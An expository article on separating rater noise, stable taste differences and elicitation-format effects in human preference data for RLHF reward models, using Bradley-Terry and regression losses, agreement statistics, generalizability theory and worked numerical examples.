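# Separating rater noise from elicitation-format bias in human preference data

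## From human judgments to reward models

Human preference data are records of people's judgments about the output of AI systems, most often about which of two answers to the same question is better. Companies that build chatbots collect them because most people can recognise a helpful answer, even though nobody can write down a formula for one. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers use the judgments to build a *reward model*, which gives any response a score, and then use the scores to train the chatbot. "Rater" here means anyone who supplies these judgments, including people the literature calls annotators, labellers or evaluators.

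Raters disagree with each other and sometimes with their own earlier judgments. The same rater may also answer differently when asked to score a response out of five than when asked to choose between two responses. These differences affect the reward model, so two reward models built from different judgments of the same responses often rank those responses differently.

### One prompt through the pipeline

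In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) divide RLHF into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model, and optimising the *policy*, the field's term for the language model being trained.

An example of the first step comes from the rater guidelines reproduced in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). The prompt is a request to describe photosynthesis and explain how light intensity affects it and how plants have adapted. Response A is longer and has a numbered list of the two stages of photosynthesis and separate entries for low and high light. Response B covers the same ground in three short paragraphs of plain prose. Both are correct. Wang and colleagues, most of them at the chip company NVIDIA, had three to five raters judge each pair in their dataset. Their guidelines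 put following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order, and present A as slightly better.

The second step is to fit the reward model, usually a language model whose last layer has been changed to output a single number. Training adjusts the model until the responses that raters preferred tend to get higher numbers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this with about 40 contractors and 33,000 prompts in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models.

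The third step needs no raters. The policy writes a response to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. In its basic form the algorithm maximises the average, over prompts $x$ and responses $y$, of

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy produces $y$ given $x$, and $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is that probability before this stage began. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes the policy for moving far from its starting point. Ouyang and colleagues ran this step on 31,000 prompts without any human labels, so a quirk in the original judgments can affect responses that no rater judged. If raters chose A for its numbered list, the reward model may learn to score numbered lists highly, and the policy may then produce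 them for questions that don't need them.

In practice, teams repeat this loop many times. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production RLHF as a continuing process in which preference data, reward models and safety policies all change.

Human preferences are only one of several training signals in 2026. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code that has to pass tests, developers tend to use that check as the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, but acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way and still needs a learned reward model. Another substitute is AI feedback, in which a language model replaces the human rater. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists it among the main extensions of RLHF. AI feedback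 is cheap but has its own measurement problems. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked eight leading models to judge where an advertisement should sit in a chatbot's answer, and even the most stable of them reversed about a quarter of their decisions when the two versions swapped places.

Human judgments can also enter training indirectly. The training recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) takes prompts from HH-RLHF, a public human preference dataset, but ignores the human labels and gets every reward from an open reward model that another team built. Any flaws in the data used to train that model carry over into the rewards.

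### The same pair in four formats

The *elicitation format* is the form in which someone asks for a judgment. Here is the photosynthesis pair in four of them.

| Elicitation format | What the rater records |
|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | A is better (or, on a graded version, slightly better) |
| Likert rating, 0 to 4 | A gets 4, B gets 3 |
| Ranking, with two more responses C and D | A, then C, then B, then D |
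| Critique | Both are correct; A has better style and formatting and adds some facts |

The choice and the critique follow Wang and colleagues' guidelines, while the ratings and the ranking are made up for illustration.

A pairwise choice doesn't show whether either response is good, since two bad answers can produce the same record as two excellent ones. Ratings measure the quality of each response but can miss small differences. Wang and colleagues point out that two responses can both earn a 3 even though one is preferable.

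A ranking of $K$ responses implies $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise choices, so four responses yield 6 and nine yield 36. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine responses at a time to collect comparisons faster. The pairs from each ranking come from one sitting and overlap heavily, so when the team shuffled them into one dataset as if each were a separate observation, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together fixed the problem.

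A critique is the only one of the four that gives a reason, but it is also the hardest to turn into a number. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture for a course on RLHF, says that written critiques are not used extensively in practice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists further types of feedback, such as corrections and implicit feedback.

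Each format comes in variants. Wang and colleagues gave raters no way to call two acceptable responses equal, because they wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, whereas an early version of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, had a tie button. The term "Likert" is also used in different ways. Lambert uses "Likert scale" for a graded pairwise choice that runs from "A much better" to "B much better", but a Likert rating in the table is a score for a single response.

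### From judgments to scores

Most reward models that learn from pairwise choices rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance that a rater prefers A to B depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and the formula gives a probability of 0.69 that a rater picks A. The log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's actual choice:

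$$L_{\text{BT}}=-\log P(\text{chosen}\succ\text{rejected})$$

If the rater picks A, the loss is $-\ln 0.69 = 0.37$. If the rater picks B, it is $-\ln 0.31 = 1.17$. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, so the unexpected choice changes the scores more than the expected one.

The gap between two scores is the log odds of the choice, so the amount of disagreement among raters sets the size of the gap. If seven raters in ten choose A, the loss is lowest when the gap is $\ln(0.7/0.3)=0.85$. If nine in ten do, the best gap is 2.20. The loss is the same whether the three raters who chose B in the first case misread the question or like short answers.

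A Bradley-Terry model's preference probabilities depend only on the difference between two responses' scores. Adding 100 to both scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single score means little by itself. On one benchmark, scores from Wang and colleagues' best reward model ranged from −33.5 to about 2.7, and they warn that such scores are meaningful only when compared with those of other responses to the same prompt.

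A *regression* reward model learns from ratings instead. It tries to predict the rating $s$ itself, and its loss is the squared error of the prediction $\hat r$:

$$L_{\text{reg}}=(\hat r-s)^2$$

The ratings in the table are 4 for A and 3 for B. If the model predicts 3.4 and 3.1, the squared errors are 0.36 and 0.01, which average 0.185. Raising both predictions by one point leaves the gap between them unchanged but increases the average loss to 0.685. A regression score therefore keeps the meaning of the rating scale, on which Wang and colleagues' raters used 3 for "mostly helpful" and 4 for "perfectly helpful".

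A drawback of training on ratings is that the reward model becomes sensitive to how people use the scale. If three raters give one response 4, 4 and 1, the prediction with the lowest loss is their mean, 3, whether the 1 reflects a real fault or a severe rater. In a pairwise choice, equal severity towards both responses would cancel out.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same answer. Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% for the raters who produced their training data and 77.3% for a separate group. Some of this agreement is due to chance, since two people choosing at random between two options will agree half the time.

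*Cohen's kappa* tries to take out the luck. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer, it is

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Krippendorff's alpha* applies a similar correction to any number of raters and any type of scale. It can also be calculated with missing answers, provided that at least two raters judged each item, as *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* explains. The *intraclass correlation* suits numerical ratings. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) explain in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* that a value near 1 means that most of the variation in the ratings reflects real differences between the things rated. Some versions of the intraclass correlation are unaffected when one rater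 always scores a point lower than everyone else.

Raw percent agreement misleads most when one answer dominates, and in preference data that answer is often "tie". Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs, and each answers "tie" 90 times, "A" 5 times and "B" 5 times. They both say "tie" on 82 pairs, both choose A on one and both choose B on one, so they agree 84% of the time. Chance alone would produce $0.9^2+0.05^2+0.05^2=81.5\%$ agreement, so kappa is only 0.14. They agree on two of the 18 pairs where at least one of them chose a winner.

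Frequent ties can inflate agreement in this way, so Ai and colleagues corrected for chance when they compared their AI judges. Real cases can be more extreme than the made-up example. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), two experts labelled 542 items and marked almost all of them "correct". They agreed on 92.1% of the items, but their kappa was −0.014.

Kappa, by contrast, can understate agreement. When nearly every item deserves the same label, chance agreement is high and kappa can be very low even if both raters are careful. An alternative statistic that assumes chance answers are evenly split gave 0.841 for the same two experts. A kappa therefore means little without the distribution of answers, and Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, advise against comparing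 kappas between studies except in broad terms.

Measured agreement also depends on which judgments are included. Wang and colleagues initially found a kappa of 0.489, weighted to penalise large disagreements more than small ones. They then kept only the three most similar judgments for each pair, and removed pairs where those three still differed widely or averaged to no preference. Kappa rose to 0.878 because this filtering removed much of the disagreement from the data, not because the raters had become more reliable.

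### When two reward models disagree

Suppose two companies collect judgments on the same responses and each fits a reward model. One model scores A above B on the photosynthesis prompt, and the other scores B above A.

The second company's raters may have been tired and clicked carelessly, or they may like short answers and would choose B again tomorrow. The company may have asked for ratings where its rival asked for choices, or it may have thrown out close pairs like this one, leaving its model little data on such cases. The data may also have been no different, and the models may differ only because training involves random numbers.

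That last possibility is serious. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten reward models with the same base model and training data gave identical responses scores with an average variance above 4. Some of this variance could be harmless, since Bradley-Terry scores can all shift up or down together without changing any ranking, so the paper also examines the gaps between responses' scores. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that reward models diverge on responses unlike their training data, and diverge more when their base models came from separate pretraining runs. When a study compares two datasets by training one reward model on each, any difference it finds may therefore come from the models rather than the data.

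Agreement statistics also cannot distinguish inconsistent raters from raters with different fixed tastes. If every rater is inconsistent and picks A 84% of the time, two raters will agree about 73% of the time, close to the figure that Ouyang and colleagues reported. If instead 84% of raters always choose A and 16% always choose B, two raters drawn at random will agree just as often, and the Bradley-Terry gap will be the same. The difference shows up only when the same people answer the question twice. The inconsistent raters will repeat their own answer about 73% of the time, while the raters with fixed tastes will repeat it every time.

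The usual notation for RLHF makes these distinctions hard to express. Casper and colleagues write feedback as a function of a human, the examples shown to that human, and random noise, which they acknowledge is a simplification. The formula includes only one human and one way of asking, so it has no separate terms for differences in taste or format. When two reward models rank the same responses differently, the difference can come from noise, taste, format, missing judgments, or randomness in training. How much does each contribute, and what would a study have to record to tell them apart?

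## Splitting disagreement into its sources

Working out how much each source contributes requires a model of what goes into a single judgment. Psychologists built such models for test scores, and the models need only small changes to fit preference data.

The simplest is *classical test theory*, which treats an observed score $X$ as a true value $T$ plus an error $E$:

$$X=T+E$$

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who watches three hours of television a day but reports two hours on one occasion and four on another. The *reliability* of a score is the share of its variance that comes from the true value $T$. If two measurements have independent errors of the same size, their correlation equals the reliability, so researchers can estimate it without knowing $T$.

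$E$ is a single term that mixes taste, inattention and format. *Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s, splits the error into parts. Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam (1965), in *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance*, illustrate it with a person's measured weight, which can vary with the time of day, the weighing machine and the observer. They call each of these a *facet*. Each facet adds a *variance component*, the part of the total variation due to that facet. The investigator decides which components count as error. For example, someone studying hour-to-hour changes in weight would keep the variation over time and treat the rest as error.

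### A model of one judgment

For preference data, let an item $i$ be a pair of responses, A and B, to one prompt. Rater $r$ judges it in format $f$, and $y_{irf}$ is how strongly the judgment favours A. With ratings, $y$ is A's rating minus B's. With choices, it is the unobserved strength of preference that decides which response the rater picks. The model is

$$y_{irf}=q_i+t_{ir}+g_{if}+e_{irf}$$

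The photosynthesis pair from the previous section shows what each term means:

- $q_i$ is the shared quality difference, or how far raters in general favour A whatever the format.
- $t_{ir}$ is the rater-by-item term. An example is one rater's lasting taste for short answers, which favours B.
- $g_{if}$ is the format-by-item term. Response A's numbered list may impress people more when the two responses sit side by side than when each gets its own score. Everyone using the format shares this shift.
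- $e_{irf}$ is the residual, which is mostly rater noise.

The model omits shifts that are the same for all items, such as those from a format in which every rater leans slightly towards the first response, because they leave correlations across items unchanged. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on generalizability theory, separates *relative* error, which changes the order of the things measured, from *absolute* error, which also includes uniform shifts. Absolute error matters more for a regression reward model, because such a model learns the level of the ratings as well as their order.

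### What more raters can fix

Averaging over $k$ raters divides the variance of the rater-by-item and residual terms by $k$, since one person's tastes and slips are independent of another's. The format term is the same for everyone on the panel, so averaging leaves it whole. The variance of a panel's average judgment is therefore

$$\sigma_q^2+\sigma_g^2+\frac{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2}{k}$$

In a hypothetical study, the variances are 1.0 for items, 0.5 for rater-by-item, 0.3 for format-by-item and 1.2 for the residual. Two panels of ten different raters judge the same items in the same format. Each panel's average has a variance of $1.0+0.3+1.7/10=1.47$. The panels share the item and format terms, so their averages have a correlation of $1.3/1.47=0.88$. If the second panel uses another format, the panels share only the item term, and the correlation falls to $1.0/1.47=0.68$.

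| Raters per panel | Same format | Different formats | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Both correlations rise with the number of raters, but the ratio stays put. Rater differences and noise appear only in the denominator, which is the same for both correlations and cancels:

$$\frac{\rho_{\text{cross}}}{\rho_{\text{same}}}=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_g^2}=\frac{1.0}{1.3}=0.77$$

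The ratio isolates the format effect. A team that compared one rater's choices with another's ratings would find a correlation of 0.33 and might conclude that the formats measure different things. But the correlation between two raters using the same format is only 0.43, so most of the shortfall from 1 would remain even with a single format.

If one format is noisier than the other, the denominator should be the geometric mean of the two same-format correlations. This is the correction for attenuation that Charles Spearman published in 1904. It is also fairly accurate when choices record only a direction. Suppose preference strengths follow a normal distribution and half the choices go to each side. With the same variances, the correlation is 0.29 between two people making choices, 0.43 between two people giving ratings, and 0.27 between a person making choices and a person giving ratings.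 The corrected ratio is 0.76, close to the true value of 0.77.

Gleser and colleagues distinguish a study that estimates the variance components from a later *decision study* that uses them to plan data collection. The usual measure for planning is the generalizability coefficient, the share of variance in the averaged scores that comes from what the investigator wants to measure. If the investigator wants to measure quality across formats, the coefficient is 0.68 for ten raters using one format and 0.72 for twenty. It is 0.76 for ten raters split evenly between two formats, because averaging now reduces the format term as well. A company that will only ever use one format could instead count $g$ as part of what it wants to measure, as Gleser and colleagues do with a fixed facet, and report 0.88 for its ten raters. Both 0.68 and 0.88 are correct, so readers have good reason to ask what any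 published reliability figure was meant to generalise over.

The calculation for two formats treats them as random draws from a larger set, which is doubtful when developers choose them deliberately. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats the scoring method as a fixed design choice, whose effect shrinks only when a study averages over several designs. In its simulations of AI judges, conventional 95% confidence intervals, which leave out the error from the choice of prompt and judge, contained the right answer less often as the number of items grew, because the intervals narrowed while that error did not shrink.

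### Recovering the four variances

Real studies don't start with the variances. They have to work backwards from correlations between single judgments of the same items. In the example, these are:

| Two judgments of the same items | Terms in common | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same rater, same format, asked twice | $q$, $t$, $g$ | 0.60 |
| Same rater, different formats | $q$, $t$ | 0.50 |
| Different raters, same format | $q$, $g$ | 0.43 |
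| Different raters, different formats | $q$ | 0.33 |

The total variance of a single judgment is 3.0. The correlations in the first and third rows differ by 0.17, which is the rater-by-item share of that variance, and $0.17\times3.0$ recovers the rater-by-item variance of 0.5. The difference between the last two rows gives the format-by-item variance in the same way. The residual share is 1 minus the first correlation.

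The rows have to match. Comparing the first two gives a ratio of $0.50/0.60=0.83$, which makes the format effect look smaller than 0.77 does, because each rater's personal taste carries over from one format to the other and raises the agreement. The 0.83 ratio measures how much of one person's stable judgment survives a change of format. For two companies with different raters, the relevant figure is 0.77.

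### What the model assumes

Gleser and colleagues list three assumptions: every combination of conditions is possible, the study samples its conditions randomly and independently, and measurement order has no effect. The model above also requires its four terms to be uncorrelated.

The sampling assumption is easy to break in preference data. If trained experts give the ratings and crowd workers make the choices, a difference between the two groups will look like a format effect. Both groups must come from the same pool and judge the same response pairs.

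The model also assumes that a format affects all raters alike. Some raters may be harsh when they give scores and lenient when they choose, and more so on some items than others. The model leaves this interaction between rater, format and item in the residual, where it looks like noise. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) had the same problem with AI raters. The study crossed patients with models, prompt templates, answer formats and views of the data, but had only one observation for each combination, so it could not separate the interaction among all five from residual error.

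Sampling error can also obscure the format effect. With 100 items and one rater in each format, the correlations of 0.43 and 0.33 each have a standard error of 0.08 or 0.09, nearly as large as the gap between them. With ten raters, the gap doubles to 0.20 and the standard errors fall to about 0.02 and 0.05. Adding raters therefore makes the format effect much easier to detect, though it doesn't reduce it.

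### What each design can identify

The last two designs in this table use several raters. In the full crossing, every rater judges every item in every format at least twice.

| Design | What it separates | What stays mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated items, same rater and format | Noise from everything stable | Shared quality, rater taste and format |
| Several raters per item, one format | What raters share from what they don't | Quality with format; taste with noise |
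| Random assignment of raters to formats, several raters per item in each | Quality, format, and individual variation | Taste with noise |
| Same raters in both formats, once each | Quality, taste and format | Noise with individual reactions to a format; carry-over |
| Full crossing with repeats | All four terms, plus individual reactions to a format | Carry-over, unless the sessions are far apart |

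Most preference datasets follow the second design at best. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* that standard practice is to collect three to five judgments per item and release them without identifiers linking each rater's judgments across items. Without these identifiers, nobody can estimate a rater's habits, and statistical tests overstate significance. One of their datasets, DICES, is a rare exception in which 123 raters each judged the safety of all 350 conversations. In simulations based on DICES with 5,000 ratings, a test comparing two models gave a p-value of 0.019 without accounting for who had rated what, and 0.045 after accounting for it.

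Repeated items are rarer still, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) included them, and its participants preferred the same response on 68% of the 75 comparisons they saw twice. However, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look perfectly reliable. In the model, that misreading is part of the rater-by-item term, along with real differences in taste, and repeating the question cannot separate the two. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria, or checking statistically whether the same question works differently in different groups.

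Randomly assigning annotators to formats gives the cleanest estimate of the format effect, provided that the analysis compares judgments across groups. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) randomly divided 15 annotators into three groups of five, which used binary choices, five-point ratings and a new format the paper proposes, respectively. It also had them repeat 10% of the examples a week later. The paper reports agreement within each group, which measures how consistently people judge in a given format. Two formats could have equal agreement but favour different responses, and only a correlation between groups would reveal this. With only five people per group, one unusual annotator's judgments could also be mistaken for an effect of the format.

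### When the first answer affects the second

Having the same raters use both formats saves money and removes differences between groups, but raters can remember their earlier answers. Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020), in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, repeated a question at the end of a web survey, about 20 minutes after respondents first answered it. They found that 60% could reproduce their earlier answer. They then compared people who said they remembered their answer with people who said they didn't, and estimated that 17% of those who reproduced their answer did so from memory. The others presumably gave the same answer because their opinion hadn't changed, or by luck.

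If raters copy their first answer one time in ten, the correlation between one rater's judgments in two formats rises from 0.50 to 0.55 in the example. A researcher who compared this with the uncontaminated same-format figure of 0.60 would miss half of the format effect. Carry-over can also exaggerate the format effect. A rater who has just written a critique may have noticed a fault that changes their next choice, and the researcher would then attribute an effect of the order to the choice format.

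*Split-Ballot Multitrait–Multimethod Designs*, a chapter on survey methods, describes reducing memory effects by leaving more time between the questions or repeating fewer of them. It is unclear how much time is enough. Schwarz and colleagues saw no decline in memory as the gap grew within their session, and spending one minute judging whether sentences were grammatical did not help people forget. They cite an older Dutch study which estimated that memory effects would take 80 minutes to disappear, or 24 minutes if the questions in between covered similar topics. Response pairs may be harder to remember than opinions about politics, or easier if one answer is strikingly bad.

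The second remedy is to give each person only some of the formats. *Differences in measurement quality depending on recall* did this with 4,401 members of a German survey panel, most of whom answered questions about trust in institutions on two of three scales. For preference data, a sensible compromise is to have every rater use two formats in random order. The raters' answers in their first format then form a randomized comparison that earlier answers in another format can't have affected, and researchers can check the rest of the data against it.

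### Several traits, several methods

The cross-format ratio needs only one question, such as which response is better overall, but asking about several qualities in several formats reveals more. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposes putting the correlations from such a study in a single table. It defines reliability as agreement between very similar ways of measuring one trait, and validity as agreement between very different ways of measuring it.

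Here is part of their made-up example matrix, with the labels changed to suit preference data. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Correctness, rated | Tone, rated | Correctness, chosen | Tone, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, rated | (0.89) | | | |
| Tone, rated | 0.51 | (0.89) | | |
| Correctness, chosen | 0.57 | 0.22 | (0.93) | |
| Tone, chosen | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.68 | (0.94) |

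The two measures of correctness correlate at 0.57. Dividing by the geometric mean of their reliabilities, as before, gives 0.63. In the same matrix, rated correctness correlates at 0.51 with rated tone but at only 0.22 with chosen tone. If the reliabilities are comparable, the extra 0.29 comes from the rating format. This could be a halo effect, in which raters who like a response give it high marks for everything.

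Real matrices can look much worse. Campbell and Fiske reprinted data from the 1930s in which schoolchildren's ratings of each other's courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of each other's honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Someone who saw only the ratings might have concluded that courteous children are honest. A preference dataset that records several qualities in a single format has the same weakness, because a strong correlation between helpfulness and correctness could come from the responses or from the format.

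### Format effect and format bias

None of these statistics shows which format is right. A *format effect* is a systematic change in answers caused by the format, and the ratio of 0.77 measures its size. *Format bias* is a format effect that moves answers away from a stated criterion, so demonstrating bias requires such a criterion.

Suppose each item is a pair of programs, exactly one of which passes a set of tests. Large panels pick the working program in 80 pairs out of 100 when they rate the programs and in 70 when they choose between them, and the extra mistakes are mostly cases where the broken program has more comments. Choices are then biased relative to passing the tests. The panels have to be large because noise also causes mistakes, so with small panels a noisier format would do worse even without a bias.

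Two formats can also agree perfectly and both be wrong. If people favour long answers equally in ratings and in choices, the preference for length goes into $q$ and the ratio is 1. Although $q$ is called the "shared quality difference", it includes any error that all the raters and formats have in common. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* similarly points out that generalising from test scores to the quality a test is supposed to measure requires further evidence, such as a comparison with trained human raters.

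Open-ended helpfulness may have no agreed criterion. Campbell and Fiske acknowledged that the line between trait and method depends on what the tester wants, since one researcher may study what another treats as a nuisance. A company that wants its chatbot to please people at first glance could treat their liking for numbered lists as part of the preference. If it instead wants them to learn about photosynthesis, it could call that liking a bias and test the claim by quizzing readers.

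### Decompositions of real data

The study closest to a fully crossed design with format as a facet used AI models as respondents. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing their memory between conversations, using five methods of asking and repeating each five times. The main analysis included only five of the models because the other three gave too many unusable answers.

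| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 17.9% |
| Method by outcome | 29.7% |
| Model by outcome | 2.7% |
| Model by method by outcome | 18.6% |
| Residual, across repeats | 31.1% |

With outcomes as items, models as raters and methods as formats, the cross-format ratio is $17.9/(17.9+29.7)=0.38$, half that of the invented example. The simple model would have wrongly counted the three-way term as noise. Hung calculates that 87.6% of the difference between models' stable preferences changed with the method. The same calculation gave 27.8% on average in simulated data with no method effect, so only the excess over that baseline is evidence of a method effect. In a projection from these variances, doubling the repeats raised the generalizability coefficient from 0.35 to 0.38, while doubling the methods raised it to 0.52.

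These figures probably overstate the disagreement to expect when human raters switch between ratings and choices. Hung's methods, which included asking for exchange rates between outcomes and finding the penalty at which a model would stop collecting points, differ much more than two ways of comparing a pair of answers. Hung also acknowledges that one method's scale may have been reversed.

Chew and colleagues give the most detailed breakdown of disagreement among human raters, but they studied a different task and did not vary the format. They used a dataset of 500 *natural language inference* items, in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled each item and explained their answers. Two months later, the same four judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing whose it was.

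Chew and colleagues fitted three logistic models, each with its own definition of what had to be explained. The variances are on the log-odds scale:

| Outcome modelled | Item | Person | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label differs from the consensus | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.05 (round) |
| Annotator later rejects their own label | 0.00 | 1.41 | – |
| Judge accepts a given label | 0.94 | 1.16 (judge), 0.02 (labeller) | 0.23 (labeller–judge pair) |

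The first two rows cover the same raters and items but give very different results, so the result depends heavily on what the analysis treats as the truth. Items matter most when an error means departing from the consensus, because some sentences are ambiguous and split the annotators. When an error means rejecting one's own earlier answer, nearly all the measured variation is between people.

In the third row, the judge's strictness and the item matter about equally, and the identity of the labeller hardly matters. When the logistic model's built-in residual variance of about 3.29 is included, judges account for about 21% of the total variance, items for 17% and particular pairings of labeller and judge for 4%, which leaves more than half unexplained. Chew and colleagues conclude that stable differences between annotators describe this dataset better than random error around a single truth.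 The evidence for stable differences is good, but the estimate of how much people vary is very rough because it rests on four people.

The 0.05 for the round is also hard to interpret as rater noise. Everyone moved from writing labels to judging explanations at the same time, so the effect of the new task can't be separated from the effect of the two-month gap. The pairings also have more than one possible explanation. Chew and colleagues caution that two annotators who regularly accept each other's labels may share an interpretation of the sentences, or just a shortcut such as counting the words the sentences have in common.

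## Rater noise and stable differences between raters

Few preference datasets ask the same rater the same question more than once, which is needed to tell rater noise apart from stable differences in taste. Researchers have therefore mostly inferred noise from low agreement between raters, and inferred differences in taste when they found reasons that seemed to explain the disagreement.

### The same choice, three days apart

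In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a study from October 2026, participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal details the participant had supplied. Participants rated each pair on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden.

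| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

A match rate of 68% doesn't mean that 32% of answers are errors, because a mismatch needs only one of the two answers to be wrong. Suppose each rater has a stable preference on each pair, and each answer matches it with probability $p$, independently of the other. The two answers agree if both match the preference or both miss it:

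$$p^2+(1-p)^2=0.68$$

The solutions are $p=0.8$ and $p=0.2$, and only 0.8 fits the assumption that raters choose the answer they prefer more than half the time. On this model, one answer in five goes against the rater's own preference. The same calculation gives $p=0.85$ for the "much better" answers and 0.71 for the "slightly better" ones.

These estimates are rough. A 95% confidence interval for the match rate is 57% to 78%, which corresponds to $p$ between 0.68 and 0.87. The true uncertainty is larger because the 75 pairs come from only ten people. The gap between strong and slight preferences is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The researchers still considered the slight preferences too inconsistent to use, and built their reward model from 291 clear ones.

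The model also doesn't allow for ties, so a rater who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" counts as a mismatch, even though they didn't switch to the other answer. In the main data, 18% of judgments were ties. If the same share of the repeats were ties, about 61 of the 75 repeats picked a winner, and 51 of those picked the same one as before. That match rate of about 83% implies that one answer in ten is an error, rather than one in five. However, a language model screened 100 pairs for each participant and kept only the 15 with the largest differences due to personal details. Pairs of more similar answers might produce more reversals.

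Raters look more consistent when items are repeated within a single session. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight annotators to rate how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then showed each annotator three pairs again with the responses swapped. The annotators repeated their exact rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and never changed a rating by more than one point. But as few as twelve items separated the two showings, so some annotators may have remembered their first rating. Judging similarity may also be easier than picking a favourite. The three-day study is a better guide to how consistently a rater would answer a week later.

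### Slips or no opinion

A very different account fits the 68% match rate equally well. Raters might have firm preferences on 36% of the pairs, always repeat those, and choose at random on the rest, which would give a match rate of $0.36+0.64\times0.5=0.68$. A third round of questions wouldn't distinguish the two accounts, since both predict that a rater gives the same answer all three times on 52% of pairs. A fourth round would help, because answers would split two against two on 15% of pairs if every answer had a 20% error rate, and on 24% if raters chose at random on some pairs.

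Survey researchers call an answer from someone with no real opinion a *non-attitude*. Ghafouri and colleagues trace the idea to a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who asked people the same political questions months apart and found that their answers were only weakly correlated. Some people had apparently answered at random, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can greatly change the distribution of answers.

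In the measurement model from the previous section, the residual includes both slips and random non-attitudes, but the two call for different remedies. Attention checks or a slower pace may reduce slips, while a person with no preference needs a way to say so, or a different question.

Letting raters call a tie adds a new kind of disagreement, in which one rater calls a tie and another picks a winner. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers, and the analysis included five of the six raters. In 63% of the disagreements between two of those five, one had called a tie and the other had picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. Some of the disagreement over ties could come from stable differences in how much better an answer must be before each person names it the winner. The analysis excluded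 the sixth rater for agreeing with the others less than they agreed among themselves. That would be sensible if the person was careless, but the same rule would just as readily exclude someone with unusual taste.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, show why one answer per question can't identify a careless rater. They model the chance that a chatbot user picks model A's response over model B's as

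$$P(\text{A})=\tfrac12+\eta\left(\mu-\tfrac12\right)$$

where $\mu$ is how often a fully attentive user would choose A, and $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. An attentive user ($\eta=1$) with a weak preference for A ($\mu=0.6$) picks A 60% of the time. A user who hardly pays attention ($\eta=0.2$) but would always prefer A on a careful reading ($\mu=1$) also picks A 60% of the time. No number of such choices can tell them apart.

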